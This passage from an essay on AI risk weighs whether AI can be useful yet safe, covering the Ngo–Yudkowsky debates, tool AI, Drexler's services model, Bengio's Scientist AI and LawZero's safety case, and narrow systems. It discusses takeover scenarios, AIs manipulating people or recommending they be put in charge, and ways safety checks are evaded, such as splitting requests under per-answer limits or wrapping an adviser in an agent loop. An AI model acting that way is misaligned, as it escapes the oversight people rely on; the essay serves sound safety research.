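Rohin Shah, who also took part in these debates, now leads safety and alignment work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that developers were running reinforcement learning on tasks of a week at most, nowhere near a year. He therefore expected models to learn to grab short-term rewards rather than form the long-range ambitions that make power worth seeking. His argument is about what models are inclined to do, so a model without such ambitions might still be able to write a year-long plan if asked. The protection also weakens as training tasks get longer.

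Ngo had made a similar distinction in 2021. He worried mostly about systems that developers reward for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. He thought these were a long way off because real-world feedback on long-term goals is slow and realistic simulations are hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed about the simulations, arguing that setting a hard problem usually takes much less effort than solving it.

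### Nine tasks

In January 2022, Ngo put his challenge to the pessimists more sharply in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon's dialogue about whether an AI could safely produce a plan to cure cancer. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout with each of these tasks:

1. Win a chess game against a grandmaster.
2. Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's.
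3. Solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers.
4. Found a billion-dollar company.
5. Cure cancer.
6. Found a ten-trillion-dollar company.
7. Take over the United States.
8. Solve the alignment problem.
9. Take over the galaxy.

The argument that the task leads to dangerous AI clearly fails for chess. Ngo thought it very probably failed for the poem too, and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to grant it for the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure in all nine cases, so its structure can't explain why it holds for some tasks and fails for others. Pessimists therefore need to say where on the list the danger begins, and why curing cancer is on the dangerous side.

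The commenter DaemonicSigil proposed that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a large company is hard and heavily involved with the real world, so it probably takes a dangerous system. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line should fall there rather than at tasks half as hard or ten times as hard.

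DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knows exactly where the line is, but thought that some tasks are definitely past it. A program that is very good at trading shares might build a billion-dollar company safely. But if the company has to sell a real product in an established industry, the AI has to outwit its competitors, and an AI that can do that is close to realizing that it could outwit people in general. DaemonicSigil drew the line at this realization, while granting that an AI might have it and still be too weak to win. That puts the line some way below the level of ability needed to cause a catastrophe, and there could be useful systems between the two.

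The two measures also change the order of the list. Another commenter thought working on the Riemann hypothesis was safer than writing the poem, because a poem's quality depends on what people think of it, and an AI might find it easier to manipulate its readers than to write well. A task's isolation from people may therefore matter more to its safety than its difficulty does.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that chess programs are safe because their makers confine the search to chess moves. A person who had to beat a grandmaster by any means would get a copy of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rather than study chess. If the task were to beat the best program in the world, the person would start by acquiring resources. A powerful general AI with the goal of being the best at chess might do the same, and might eventually kill its rivals.

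Ngo agreed with nearly all of this but thought it didn't address his question. A highly capable, highly agentic AI will probably do undesirable things whatever task it gets, so its behavior reveals little about the task. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. An unlimited optimizer would be dangerous even if its task were to play chess, but the first program to beat a grandmaster was not an unlimited optimizer.

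He didn't expect the first AI able to do groundbreaking science to be narrow by the standards of the time. He hoped that, relative to humans, it would be much worse at taking over the world than at science. Humans are the reverse, since they came to dominate the planet long before they could solve the Riemann hypothesis. As another commenter noted, this order may partly reflect what people were interested in, so it is an imperfect guide to which task is harder.

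Ngo's argument depends on how much scientific skill useful research takes, how much skill at seizing power a takeover takes, and how an AI's two skills compare. As a made-up example, suppose the research takes a skill of 100 and the takeover a skill of 60. If an AI's skill at seizing power is always half its scientific skill, it becomes useful at a scientific skill of 100 and dangerous at 120. If the fraction is 0.7, it becomes dangerous at about 86, before it is useful. Being worse at seizing power than at science therefore helps only if the difference is large enough, and Ngo accepts that sufficiently general systems would eventually be able to seize power easily anyway. Even in the first case, improving a barely useful AI by 20% makes it dangerous, so this middle ground would fail the test of surviving modest changes unless developers deliberately stopped there.

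### Theorem proving and science

Yudkowsky had already partly answered Ngo's question in 2021, by explaining why science is more dangerous than proving theorems. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Forming scientific hypotheses also requires a model of the real world, whereas pure mathematics need not describe anything on Earth. Many kinds of science also require experiments. To design one, an AI has to search for an arrangement whose results would distinguish between hypotheses, which is already planning in the real world.

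Ngo thought these differences were matters of degree. Physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics are at one end, and people moving around in physical bodies are at the other. An AI that reads a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, is much closer to the first. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI analyzing data from experiments it had no part in might be safer than one doing active science. But he objected that the amount of real-world planning matters less than the machinery it needs, just as asking people in the sixteenth century for a single mRNA vaccine would be asking for nearly as much as a hundred million.

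That is a good objection to counting experiments, but it doesn't show that all planning uses the same machinery. An AI that chooses which of 50 chemicals to mix next is planning in the real world, and its model of chemistry doesn't need to include people.

Yudkowsky conceded more about mathematics than summaries of his views usually suggest. He imagined aliens offering to save the world in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. People could try to build a shallow mind that learned a huge number of proof patterns by practicing against itself. It might never understand mathematics as deeply as humans do, but wide memory and deep search might be enough. It would need an outer program to direct the search, like the one in the game-playing system AlphaZero, but that program might not have to reflect on itself. He thought it plausible that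 a theorem prover could be superhuman without being agentic. He also said he was "pretty fine" with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended.

He wasn't sure the approach would work, and he warned that the reasoning people use in mathematics may be closer to the reasoning they use on each other than it seems. His main reservation was that he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop other groups from building dangerous AI. A superhuman mathematician could therefore be perfectly safe and still not count as a middle ground by his strict standard of usefulness, though it would count by an ordinary standard, at least for as long as nobody could easily adapt it to other work.

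### Help before the danger point

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed the strict standard itself. In June 2022, he published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) in reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which had appeared that month and sets out 43 reasons to expect disaster. Christiano accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, but he rejects the idea that a useful AI has to make a single decisive move that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. He argues that AI could reduce the risk in smaller ways, by advancing alignment research or by demonstrating the danger convincingly. In the made-up example, this lowers the scientific skill that counts as useful to somewhere below 100.

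Christiano expects AI to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose improvements well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He expects early systems to carry out big projects by learning small tasks with quick feedback and then combining them in large collaborations, at first with many humans. Because these systems would also be fast and cheap, they could have a huge effect on the world while still being worse than people in many ways. He first suggested that they would make human work on alignment obsolete, but withdrew this when a commenter questioned it, though he still thought their contribution might be large.

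Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that alignment research is among the most dangerous work to give an AI, since it involves writing AI code and modeling human psychology in great detail. Christiano thinks an AI could become superhuman at research around the same time as it becomes superhuman at manipulating people, or somewhat earlier. He expects developers to train it mainly for research, give it research tools and have many copies work together. He also thinks humans are unusually bad at research compared with persuasion, because they did not evolve to do it. This applies Ngo's argument about comparative disadvantage to one specific danger, which makes the argument stronger. But Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. An AI that has to explain its research to people will also get some practice at persuasion.

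He also thinks that people could check much of the AI's work, because in nearly every field verifying a good idea is far easier than coming up with one. This argument is most convincing for proofs and for experiments that anyone can repeat, and less convincing for a claim that an AI will behave well in a situation that has never arisen.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team responded anonymously to each claim on Yudkowsky's list, speaking only for themselves. Most accepted that the best methods for solving the problems we want solved readily generalize to problems we would rather leave unsolved. Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars supports this claim, which is the third step of the pessimists' argument.

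But they disagreed about whether narrow AI is too weak to help, and whether anything strong enough to help must be able to kill everyone. Some thought that narrow AI could help people cooperate to avoid building dangerous systems. Two who disagreed with Yudkowsky about narrow AI did so more on principle than because they had a plan, and one of them called it a problem to solve, not something people could "just do". Most of the team rejected his idea of a single decisive act. Eight people are a small sample, but their answers show that someone can accept that abilities generalize and still expect a safe and useful range. They disagreed largely about how much power it takes to make the world safe.

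Shah's 2025 interview with Wiblin supports Christiano on the order of events. Shah expects ability to keep rising smoothly with computing power and labor, so a huge unexpected jump from one model to the next is unlikely. Because much alignment research looks very similar to the research that makes AI more capable, an AI that greatly speeds up one should also speed up the other, if companies are willing to devote the computing power to it. He is much less confident that AI will speed up governance. He considers catastrophic misalignment plausible, but has seen no argument strong enough to make him expect it by default.

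He also warns that a model's inclinations could change a lot between versions, because small changes in the later stages of training can have large effects. Danger could therefore increase suddenly even if ability grows smoothly.

A contributor to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that the hard part is stopping at an AI that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than humans. Even gradual and predictable progress could end in a jump to superintelligence if nobody interrupts it. Christiano's plan depends on getting AI help early enough to use it, and competition between developers could shorten the time available.

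### Whether there is a threshold left to cross

If general intelligence is all or nothing, as Ruthenis believes, there is no such period of useful help. The commenter who compared general intelligence to the very low threshold for Turing-completeness developed the objection further in an exchange below *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. They asked whether the supposed threshold lies in a mind's architecture, in the algorithms it runs or in what it has learned.

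A general architecture needs little more than memory and a simple control system, which computers have had for decades. General planning algorithms also exist, at least on paper, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every possible computable model of its world. AIXI is far too inefficient to use, and approximations to it have not brought the gains that other improvements have. The remaining component is what the mind has learned. Humans gradually accumulated far more knowledge than other animals because language let them pass it on. Developers already supervise this kind of gradual learning when they train AI.

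Ruthenis replied that the important algorithm is one that can plan with a completely new concept, before any practice. Suppose you forget everything about tic-tac-toe, someone tells you the rules, and in an hour you have to play against a machine that moves at random. You would soon see that the center square is valuable, without having to lose games first. An animal learns whether a new fruit is good by eating it. The commenter answered that animals can form abstract ideas too, but nobody can tell them the rules of a game. Language may explain the difference without any special planning algorithm.

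The commenter's explanation is simpler, and it fits language models better, since they improved greatly without any obvious moment when a general planner appeared. A low threshold is encouraging in one way for people who hope for a middle ground. It removes the reason to expect a sudden change in how AI thinks, so we can learn about later systems from experiments on today's. But it also means that today's systems may already have the basic mechanisms for harmful planning and lack only knowledge and reliability, which further training can supply.

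### Where the predictions differ

Some apparent disagreements are smaller than they look. In 2021, Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that would destroy the world if someone ran it with much more computing power. Christiano also expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, or possibly months. Nor does the Riemann hypothesis divide Yudkowsky from Ngo, since both thought that AI might prove it before any catastrophe. They and their allies differ about what AI can do before it becomes able to cause a catastrophe:

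| Question | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Which hard tasks come first? | Yudkowsky: theorem proving might, but not designing molecular machines that proteins can build | Ngo: theorem proving, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of science |
| Can AI make a real difference to alignment research while it is still too weak to be catastrophic? | Yudkowsky: almost certainly not | Christiano: probably, starting with small contributions |
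| Could an AI trained only to answer questions easily learn to act in the world? | Yudkowsky: yes, since the two need nearly the same machinery | Ngo: no, it would be more like teaching science to a chimpanzee |
| Will AI be superhuman at research before it is superhuman at manipulation? | Yudkowsky, as Christiano reads him: not by a useful margin | Christiano: it could go either way, but research has the advantage |
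| How will general ability arrive? | Ruthenis: abruptly, once the core algorithm forms | Ngo, Christiano and Shah: gradually |

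## AI that advises or predicts instead of acting

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI that only answers questions could easily learn to act. Several proposals for a middle ground assume that answering questions can be kept separate from acting. These proposals keep an AI's general knowledge and reasoning but leave the acting to people, in the hope that an adviser without its own goals won't turn against the people it advises.

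### Google Maps as a model for general AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. In the passage, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he uses Google Maps as an example. Google Maps plans routes far better than any person, but it only shows the driver a route, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another.

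A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, works out which action would best achieve some aim, then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives. An agent does the same calculation and carries out the action. He thought a general AI could work as a tool, which would remove much of the need to give it exactly the right goals. His tool differs from the way MIRI's writers usually pictured an AI that only answers questions, which was as an AI with goals of its own that people keep locked in a box.

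Karnofsky also mentioned Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It acted as a contestant, but it could just as easily have listed its best answers with a score for each. The example also counts against his argument, because a similarly small change could turn such a tool back into a contestant.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* describes the proposal as a "planning Oracle" that doesn't modify itself. He argues that Google Maps is safe because its programmers knew what makes a good route, and because everything a driver needs to check fits on a map. A plan to cure cancer would have countless effects, so the AI would have to choose which ones to show. It would need to know which effects people care about, and teaching it that is a large part of the problem the tool was meant to avoid. If it chose whatever explanation users were most likely to approve, it would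 be persuading them rather than informing them.

Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for plans that nobody can check. It is weaker for a proof or a molecule that a laboratory can test in a dish, because the user doesn't have to rely on the AI's account. Some readers complained at the time that he had picked the most powerful tool imaginable and ignored the rest.

### Many services and no central agent

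In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether general AI has to be a single system. He argued that people who study superintelligence had borrowed the idea of a mind with goals from idealized models of human decision-makers. He preferred to start from how people make AI, which is through research and development. That work consists of tasks that AI can gradually take over. Technology could then improve itself very quickly without any system that has self-improvement as its goal.

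He calls the result comprehensive AI services. In an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), he explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

Suppose a company wants a new drug. One service searches the literature, another proposes molecules, a third predicts their side effects, and a fourth drafts a clinical trial. Each gets a limited task, a budget and a deadline, and stops when it finishes. If no service can handle some step, another service develops one that can. Together the services can do almost anything, but none of them needs a lasting goal that covers the whole project, and people can inspect what they pass to one another.

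Drexler accepts that people may build agents. *Comprehensive AI services* quotes him as calling them "a class of service-providing products", not a necessary engine of progress. According to Shah's 2019 summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI services could surpass human abilities before any single, general agent exists.

Drexler called his Comprehensive AI Services model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019). As a description, it has had mixed success. Companies mainly built a few general models and used each for thousands of tasks, instead of building thousands of specialized systems. Drexler revisited his model after language models arrived, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, and still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Software can call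 one general model many times, with a separate limited task each time. But the boundaries between services then exist only in the software around the model, and the model can do all the tasks.

Drexler argues well that hard projects don't need one mind with one overriding goal, but the system he describes could still be used to plan harm. A short program that repeatedly calls services to propose actions, predict results and compare outcomes is an agent. In his model, people have a reason not to write that program, because they can get most of what they want without it.

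### How Scientist AI works

The most detailed recent proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues identify intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions available to a system) as the three ingredients of agency. They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Their "Scientist AI" has intelligence but no goals, and it can only give probabilities.

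It has two parts. The first is a world model that generates theories to explain the data. Each theory describes causes and effects in ordinary language or mathematics, and gets a weight that depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is. Every extra bit of length halves the weight, so a theory that is 10 bits longer than another that fits equally well gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Ideally it averages over all the theories. Suppose one theory of how a drug works has 70% of the weight and predicts a 1% risk of liver damage, while a rival has 30% of the weight and predicts a 60% risk. The inference machine should report a risk of about 19%. A system that used only the leading theory would report 1%, which might lead someone to approve the drug.

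Nobody can average over every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. The world model generates artificial examples to train it. Bengio and his co-authors compare this with Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. That network can train on as many simulated games as the available computing power allows.

Bengio's team tries to keep goals out of its system in several ways. The training data is fixed, and training adjusts only the network's internal numbers, so the system can't raise its score by changing the world. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan over time. A theory that included a hidden agenda would get less weight, because describing the agenda would take extra bits.

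People write to persuade, flatter and deceive, and a model that learns to continue their sentences may learn to do the same. The Scientist AI proposal tries to avoid this by attaching a source to each claim. For example, Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, but it is true that he wrote it. The system learns from the fact that he wrote it and treats the truth of the claim as something to work out. If the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model might start repeating them, whereas Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who make them.

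To help with research, the system would also suggest experiments, favoring those whose results should reduce its uncertainty the most. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment would fully distinguish them if they predict opposite results with certainty, but not at all if they predict the same result. People would then decide whether to run the suggested experiment.

This answers part of Yudkowsky's argument that active science needs an agent. But choosing experiments is still a form of planning, so Scientist AI has much of the machinery a planner needs, even though it has no lasting goals.

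### What LawZero has published

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI. LawZero began in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. By September 2026 it had also received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

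*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes the design as a generator and an estimator. The generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the estimator estimates how likely they are to be true. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator can recognize them, much as a court can hear from a biased advocate.

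A formal safety case followed in July. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider every predictor that training might produce. They call a predictor dangerous if giving its answers, after a safety check, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers at all. Then they sort the predictors into bands according to how well each does on the training objective. Their main result is

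probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The team expects *R* to be tiny because causing a catastrophe would take many false reassurances that all fit together. Suppose a plot needs 40 harmful actions to pass the safety check, and the predictor wrongly approves each with probability 1/10. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 40 pass is 10^-40. The team expects *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. This property, which they call consequence invariance, permits questions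 about the future but rules out choosing a predictor because its answers led to a result somebody liked.

Nobody has measured either number for a real system. Formally, *C* only has to be finite, but a value of a trillion would make the bound in the example worthless. A random network is also weak evidence of what training will find, since training searches for very unusual networks. A predictor's mistakes may not be independent, either. A single false belief, such as that some company is trustworthy, could lead it to approve all 40 actions.

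The argument gives a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system that learns by trying to please people or achieve results, but it covers nothing else. LawZero acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument leaves out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, and larger systems that act on the predictor's answers. There is also no finished algorithm for attaching sources to claims, only a list of requirements.

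In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers but no working Scientist AI. One paper reports experiments on existing language models, which could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March that much work remained. So there is no evidence yet about how well a Scientist AI would predict or how much it would help a scientist.

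### When someone acts on the answers

A plan works no matter who thought of it. If an adviser with no goals designs a new pathogen and a person makes it, the pathogen is no less dangerous. The Raemon dialogue argues that a plan can also be harmful when the person asking for it had a good purpose and didn't notice the danger.

An AI adviser is also very easy to turn into an agent. Anyone who always plays the top-rated move from a program that rates chess moves has turned it into a chess player without altering it. Bengio and his co-authors would call an ordinary classifier goalless but a chess player goal-directed. They describe how a user could similarly turn Scientist AI, a general adviser, into an agent by asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, adding what happened to the next question, and repeating. The software for this could be very short, and it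 would supply the memory and the goal that the designers had left out.

An AI that only gives advice might sometimes recommend putting itself in charge. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone who asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources and may be more capable than the others, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The AI could recommend this without any desire for control, because that plan may score highest.

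Even honest predictions can shape events. Suppose a trusted AI predicts a 90% chance that a bank will fail. Customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the AI had predicted a 1% chance, they would have left their money in and the bank would have survived. Either prediction would have looked accurate afterwards, so an AI rewarded for real-world accuracy has some freedom to choose what happens.

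Bengio's team would ask "what would happen if your answer were 90%?" and repeat the question for other possible answers, or ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. The first method lets a person see the choice and make it openly, but getting accurate answers to such questions is still an unsolved problem.

#### Asking for predictions instead of plans

A more general defense is to let people make the plans. An engineer could describe a bridge and ask how likely it is to collapse, but couldn't ask how to build a better one. Predictions would still be very valuable, but the user would lose much of the creativity that makes a middle ground attractive.

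This restriction is also hard to enforce, because someone can build a plan out of predictions. Suppose the robot with ten possible actions has a job of 20 steps. For each possible first action, a user could ask how likely a skilled operator would be to finish the job after the robot took it. The user picks the action with the highest probability, then does the same for each later step. This takes only 200 questions, while asking about every possible plan would be infeasible. If the predictor is good enough, it does all the difficult searching in order to answer them.

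Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that would block this. Members of the public could ask only about facts, not about how agents would behave. That would exclude asking what an expert chemist would do, as well as the question about the skilled operator. However, it would also exclude a lot of useful work in economics, public health and security that depends on predicting people. Nor would the rule stop whoever runs the system, because the system could still predict agents. The designers need that ability, because a safety check can't judge whether an action will hurt anyone without predicting how people will respond.

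#### Using the predictor as a safety check

LawZero's main answer is to put the predictor between an agent and the world. When the agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance that it would break a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of the rule, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The predictor would first estimate the likely consequences, but the paper also argues for independent verification and operational controls, because a good forecast doesn't by itself secure the rest of the system.

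The same check can apply to the predictor's own answers. In the July 2026 design, the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set factor. But if the limit is about 10% per answer, 20 answers just below it could together make the odds nearly seven times higher. In Soares's story about the bacterium, the AI similarly gets around its reviewers by sending a dozen short requests before the long one. Bengio's team also sets a limit for the whole series of answers, and their argument works only if the check on each answer is strict enough to keep the total within that limit.

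This use of a predictor makes sense even if the world needs agents. It gives the agent's developers a second opinion from a system that didn't learn to pursue the agent's goal. But it doesn't make the combined system much less capable. Bengio's team says that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so a strong agent needs a predictor that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anyone who controls the software could also remove the check.

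Scientist AI's proposers acknowledge that technical measures alone can't prevent misuse, and they call for restricted access, laws and international treaties. Scientist AI is therefore mainly an attempt to control inclination. If it works, it could prevent the outcome that worries the pessimists most, a catastrophe in which an AI pursues goals that nobody gave it. It would not be a stable middle ground as defined here, because a modest amount of extra software could turn it into a planner for any goal.

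### Whether tools stay tools

The extra software may come from ordinary businesses rather than criminals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools: agents are worth more money, and they become more intelligent because choosing actions improves learning.

Agents have an economic advantage over tools that wait for human approval, and it grows as AI gets faster because the human accounts for more of the delay. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and an AI needs five seconds for each. An agent finishes in a little over eight minutes. If a person spends a minute approving each step, the job takes about 108 minutes, or 13 times as long. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the agent finishes in 50 seconds, but the tool still takes about 101 minutes, or about 120 times as long. In high-speed trading,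 an adviser that waits for a human is too slow to compete with a program that trades within milliseconds.

People could approve a whole plan at the start, or only the steps that spend money or can't be undone, instead of approving every step. This requires much less supervision, but it also makes the tool more like an agent.

Branwen's second argument is that a learner can need far less data when it chooses what to test. For example, a machine might have about a thousand settings, working at low ones and failing at high ones. A learner that chooses its own tests starts in the middle and halves the range each time, so it finds the exact point of failure in about ten tests. A learner given results for random settings needs about 1,500 on average. Branwen extends this to choices inside the AI, such as which examples to study, how long to think about a problem and when to consult a database.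 An AI that learns to make these choices well should become better even at pure prediction.

The evidence for Branwen's learning argument is mixed. Language models gained most of their breadth by predicting a fixed collection of text that they did not choose, which is the opposite of what the argument would suggest. Developers then made them much better at hard problems by rewarding good results and letting them reason for longer, which fits the argument well.

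But few of these choices require freedom to act in the outside world. An AI can decide to think for another minute without being allowed to send emails. Scientist AI would pick informative experiments and leave people to run them, so it could get part of the benefit. How much it would lose by waiting for people depends on the field. A day of human review hardly matters when an experiment takes three months, but review takes nearly all the time when the experiment is code that runs in a second.

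#### What companies sell

The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. OpenAI, for example, launched ChatGPT agent for paying subscribers in July 2025. It carries out tasks on the web instead of just answering questions about them.

A product launch shows that a company expects people to want an AI that acts for them. It doesn't show how often people let the AI spend money or send messages, or whether they stop using AI that only answers questions. Agents and advisers are also hard to separate, since someone can use an agent only to answer questions. Some products that only give advice have clearly kept their users, such as Google Maps, which people still use to plan routes before driving themselves.

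AI systems will probably remain advisers longest where a person has to act anyway, or where the law makes a person responsible for the decision, as with a doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis. The pressure to remove the person is much stronger for work done entirely on a computer, including much alignment research, because the AI can already do every step.

If tools eventually become agents, it may matter how capable the tools are by then. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that models that plan well but don't act could build up a reserve of ability, which the first serious agents would inherit all at once. The essay considers speeding up research on agents and slowing work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the reserve is still small. This makes sense only if restrictions on agents are bound to fail. If they could hold for even ten years, people could use that time and the tools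 to work on making agents safe.

LawZero faces the same pressure. It expects researchers to use Scientist AI as a tool, but it also wants AI companies to buy or adopt it as a safety check on their agents, which would give a predictor a place in a market that is moving towards agents. LawZero also says agentic extensions are among its "directions of current research", but the July safety case doesn't cover them.

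## Systems confined to one field

One proposal confines each AI system to one field but allows it strong search and sometimes even independent action. This differs from an adviser like Scientist AI, which has broad knowledge but leaves action to people. Under the proposal, one system would play chess, another would predict how proteins fold, and a third would design drugs. Each could be far better than any human at its task with no information about its developers or a world it could take over.

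Some systems confined to one field already exist, so there is much more evidence about them than about Scientist AI. The main dispute is over how much valuable work they can do.

### Who proposes it now

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He defines autonomy as acting independently, generality as covering many kinds of task, and intelligence as doing them well. He thinks systems with only one of these properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model or AlphaGo, cause the fewest problems. Systems with two are more useful but riskier.

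Under Aguirre's plan, developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be strictly liable for any harm. They could avoid the toughest rules by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive. Governments would also cap the computing power that anyone can use to train or run AI. These caps would barely affect many narrow systems. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4.

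Aguirre points out that a narrow system can surprise people and still be predictable in the ways that matter most. People can't foresee a top chess program's moves, but they know it will only play chess. He also thinks people would lose surprisingly little by doing without general superhuman AI. To improve nuclear physics, he writes, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because human physicists could use better tools. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer.

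Aguirre admits in a footnote that the three properties are hard to keep apart, since pushing one very far tends to raise the others. He also wants to combine narrow systems into larger ones that are both general and highly capable. The combined system might be close to AGI even if none of its parts were, so its safety would depend on the controls around it. Aguirre wants mathematical proofs that those controls work, but so far engineers can prove only simple properties of fairly short programs.

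Microsoft has a commercial version of the proposal. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. He says a series of these would be easier to align and contain than one unbounded system. His main examples are medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. The companion would not really be confined to one field, since it would teach people, support them emotionally and help them get things done. Suleyman also rejects the idea of a race to AGI, though Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), interpreted the launch as an attempt to catch up in that race.

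#### Microsoft's medical system

Microsoft began with medical diagnosis. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI*, Suleyman had a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence within two or three years. In the company's system, MAI-DxO, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

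In October 2026, *Science* published a fuller study, which found the system more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of 304 cases, while doctors scored 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and web searches. It also reports that the system scored 80% and doctors 47% on records from emergency admissions. The study didn't test specialists or teams, who usually handle cases as hard as those 304. Microsoft has now started a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

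These results are impressive, but they come from general models, not from an AI confined to medicine. Much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and the best scores came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors at Diagnosing Difficult Cases* (Syzov, 2026). MAI-DxO applies those models to medicine but, as with Drexler's services, they can still do other work, such as writing code or planning a business.

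*Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft is also building its own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. Tuning a general model for medicine makes it better at medicine without necessarily removing its other skills. Microsoft has therefore shown that AI can be very useful to doctors, but not that a medicine-only AI would be.

### Creativity inside a closed world

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is a much purer example of a narrow system. It learned chess from the rules alone, without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these outputs to decide which continuations to explore, and it usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays those moves in games against itself, and training then adjusts the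 network to predict both the search's choices and the result of each game.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search finds that it wins and spends 60% of its effort on it. Training then moves the network's probability towards 60%. In similar positions, the network will suggest the sacrifice sooner, leaving the search more time to look further ahead. Repeating this over 44 million games made AlphaZero stronger than any human. Silver and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018) that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the leading conventional program.

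AlphaZero is a planner in the full sense, and it found ideas that strong human players didn't have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to people.

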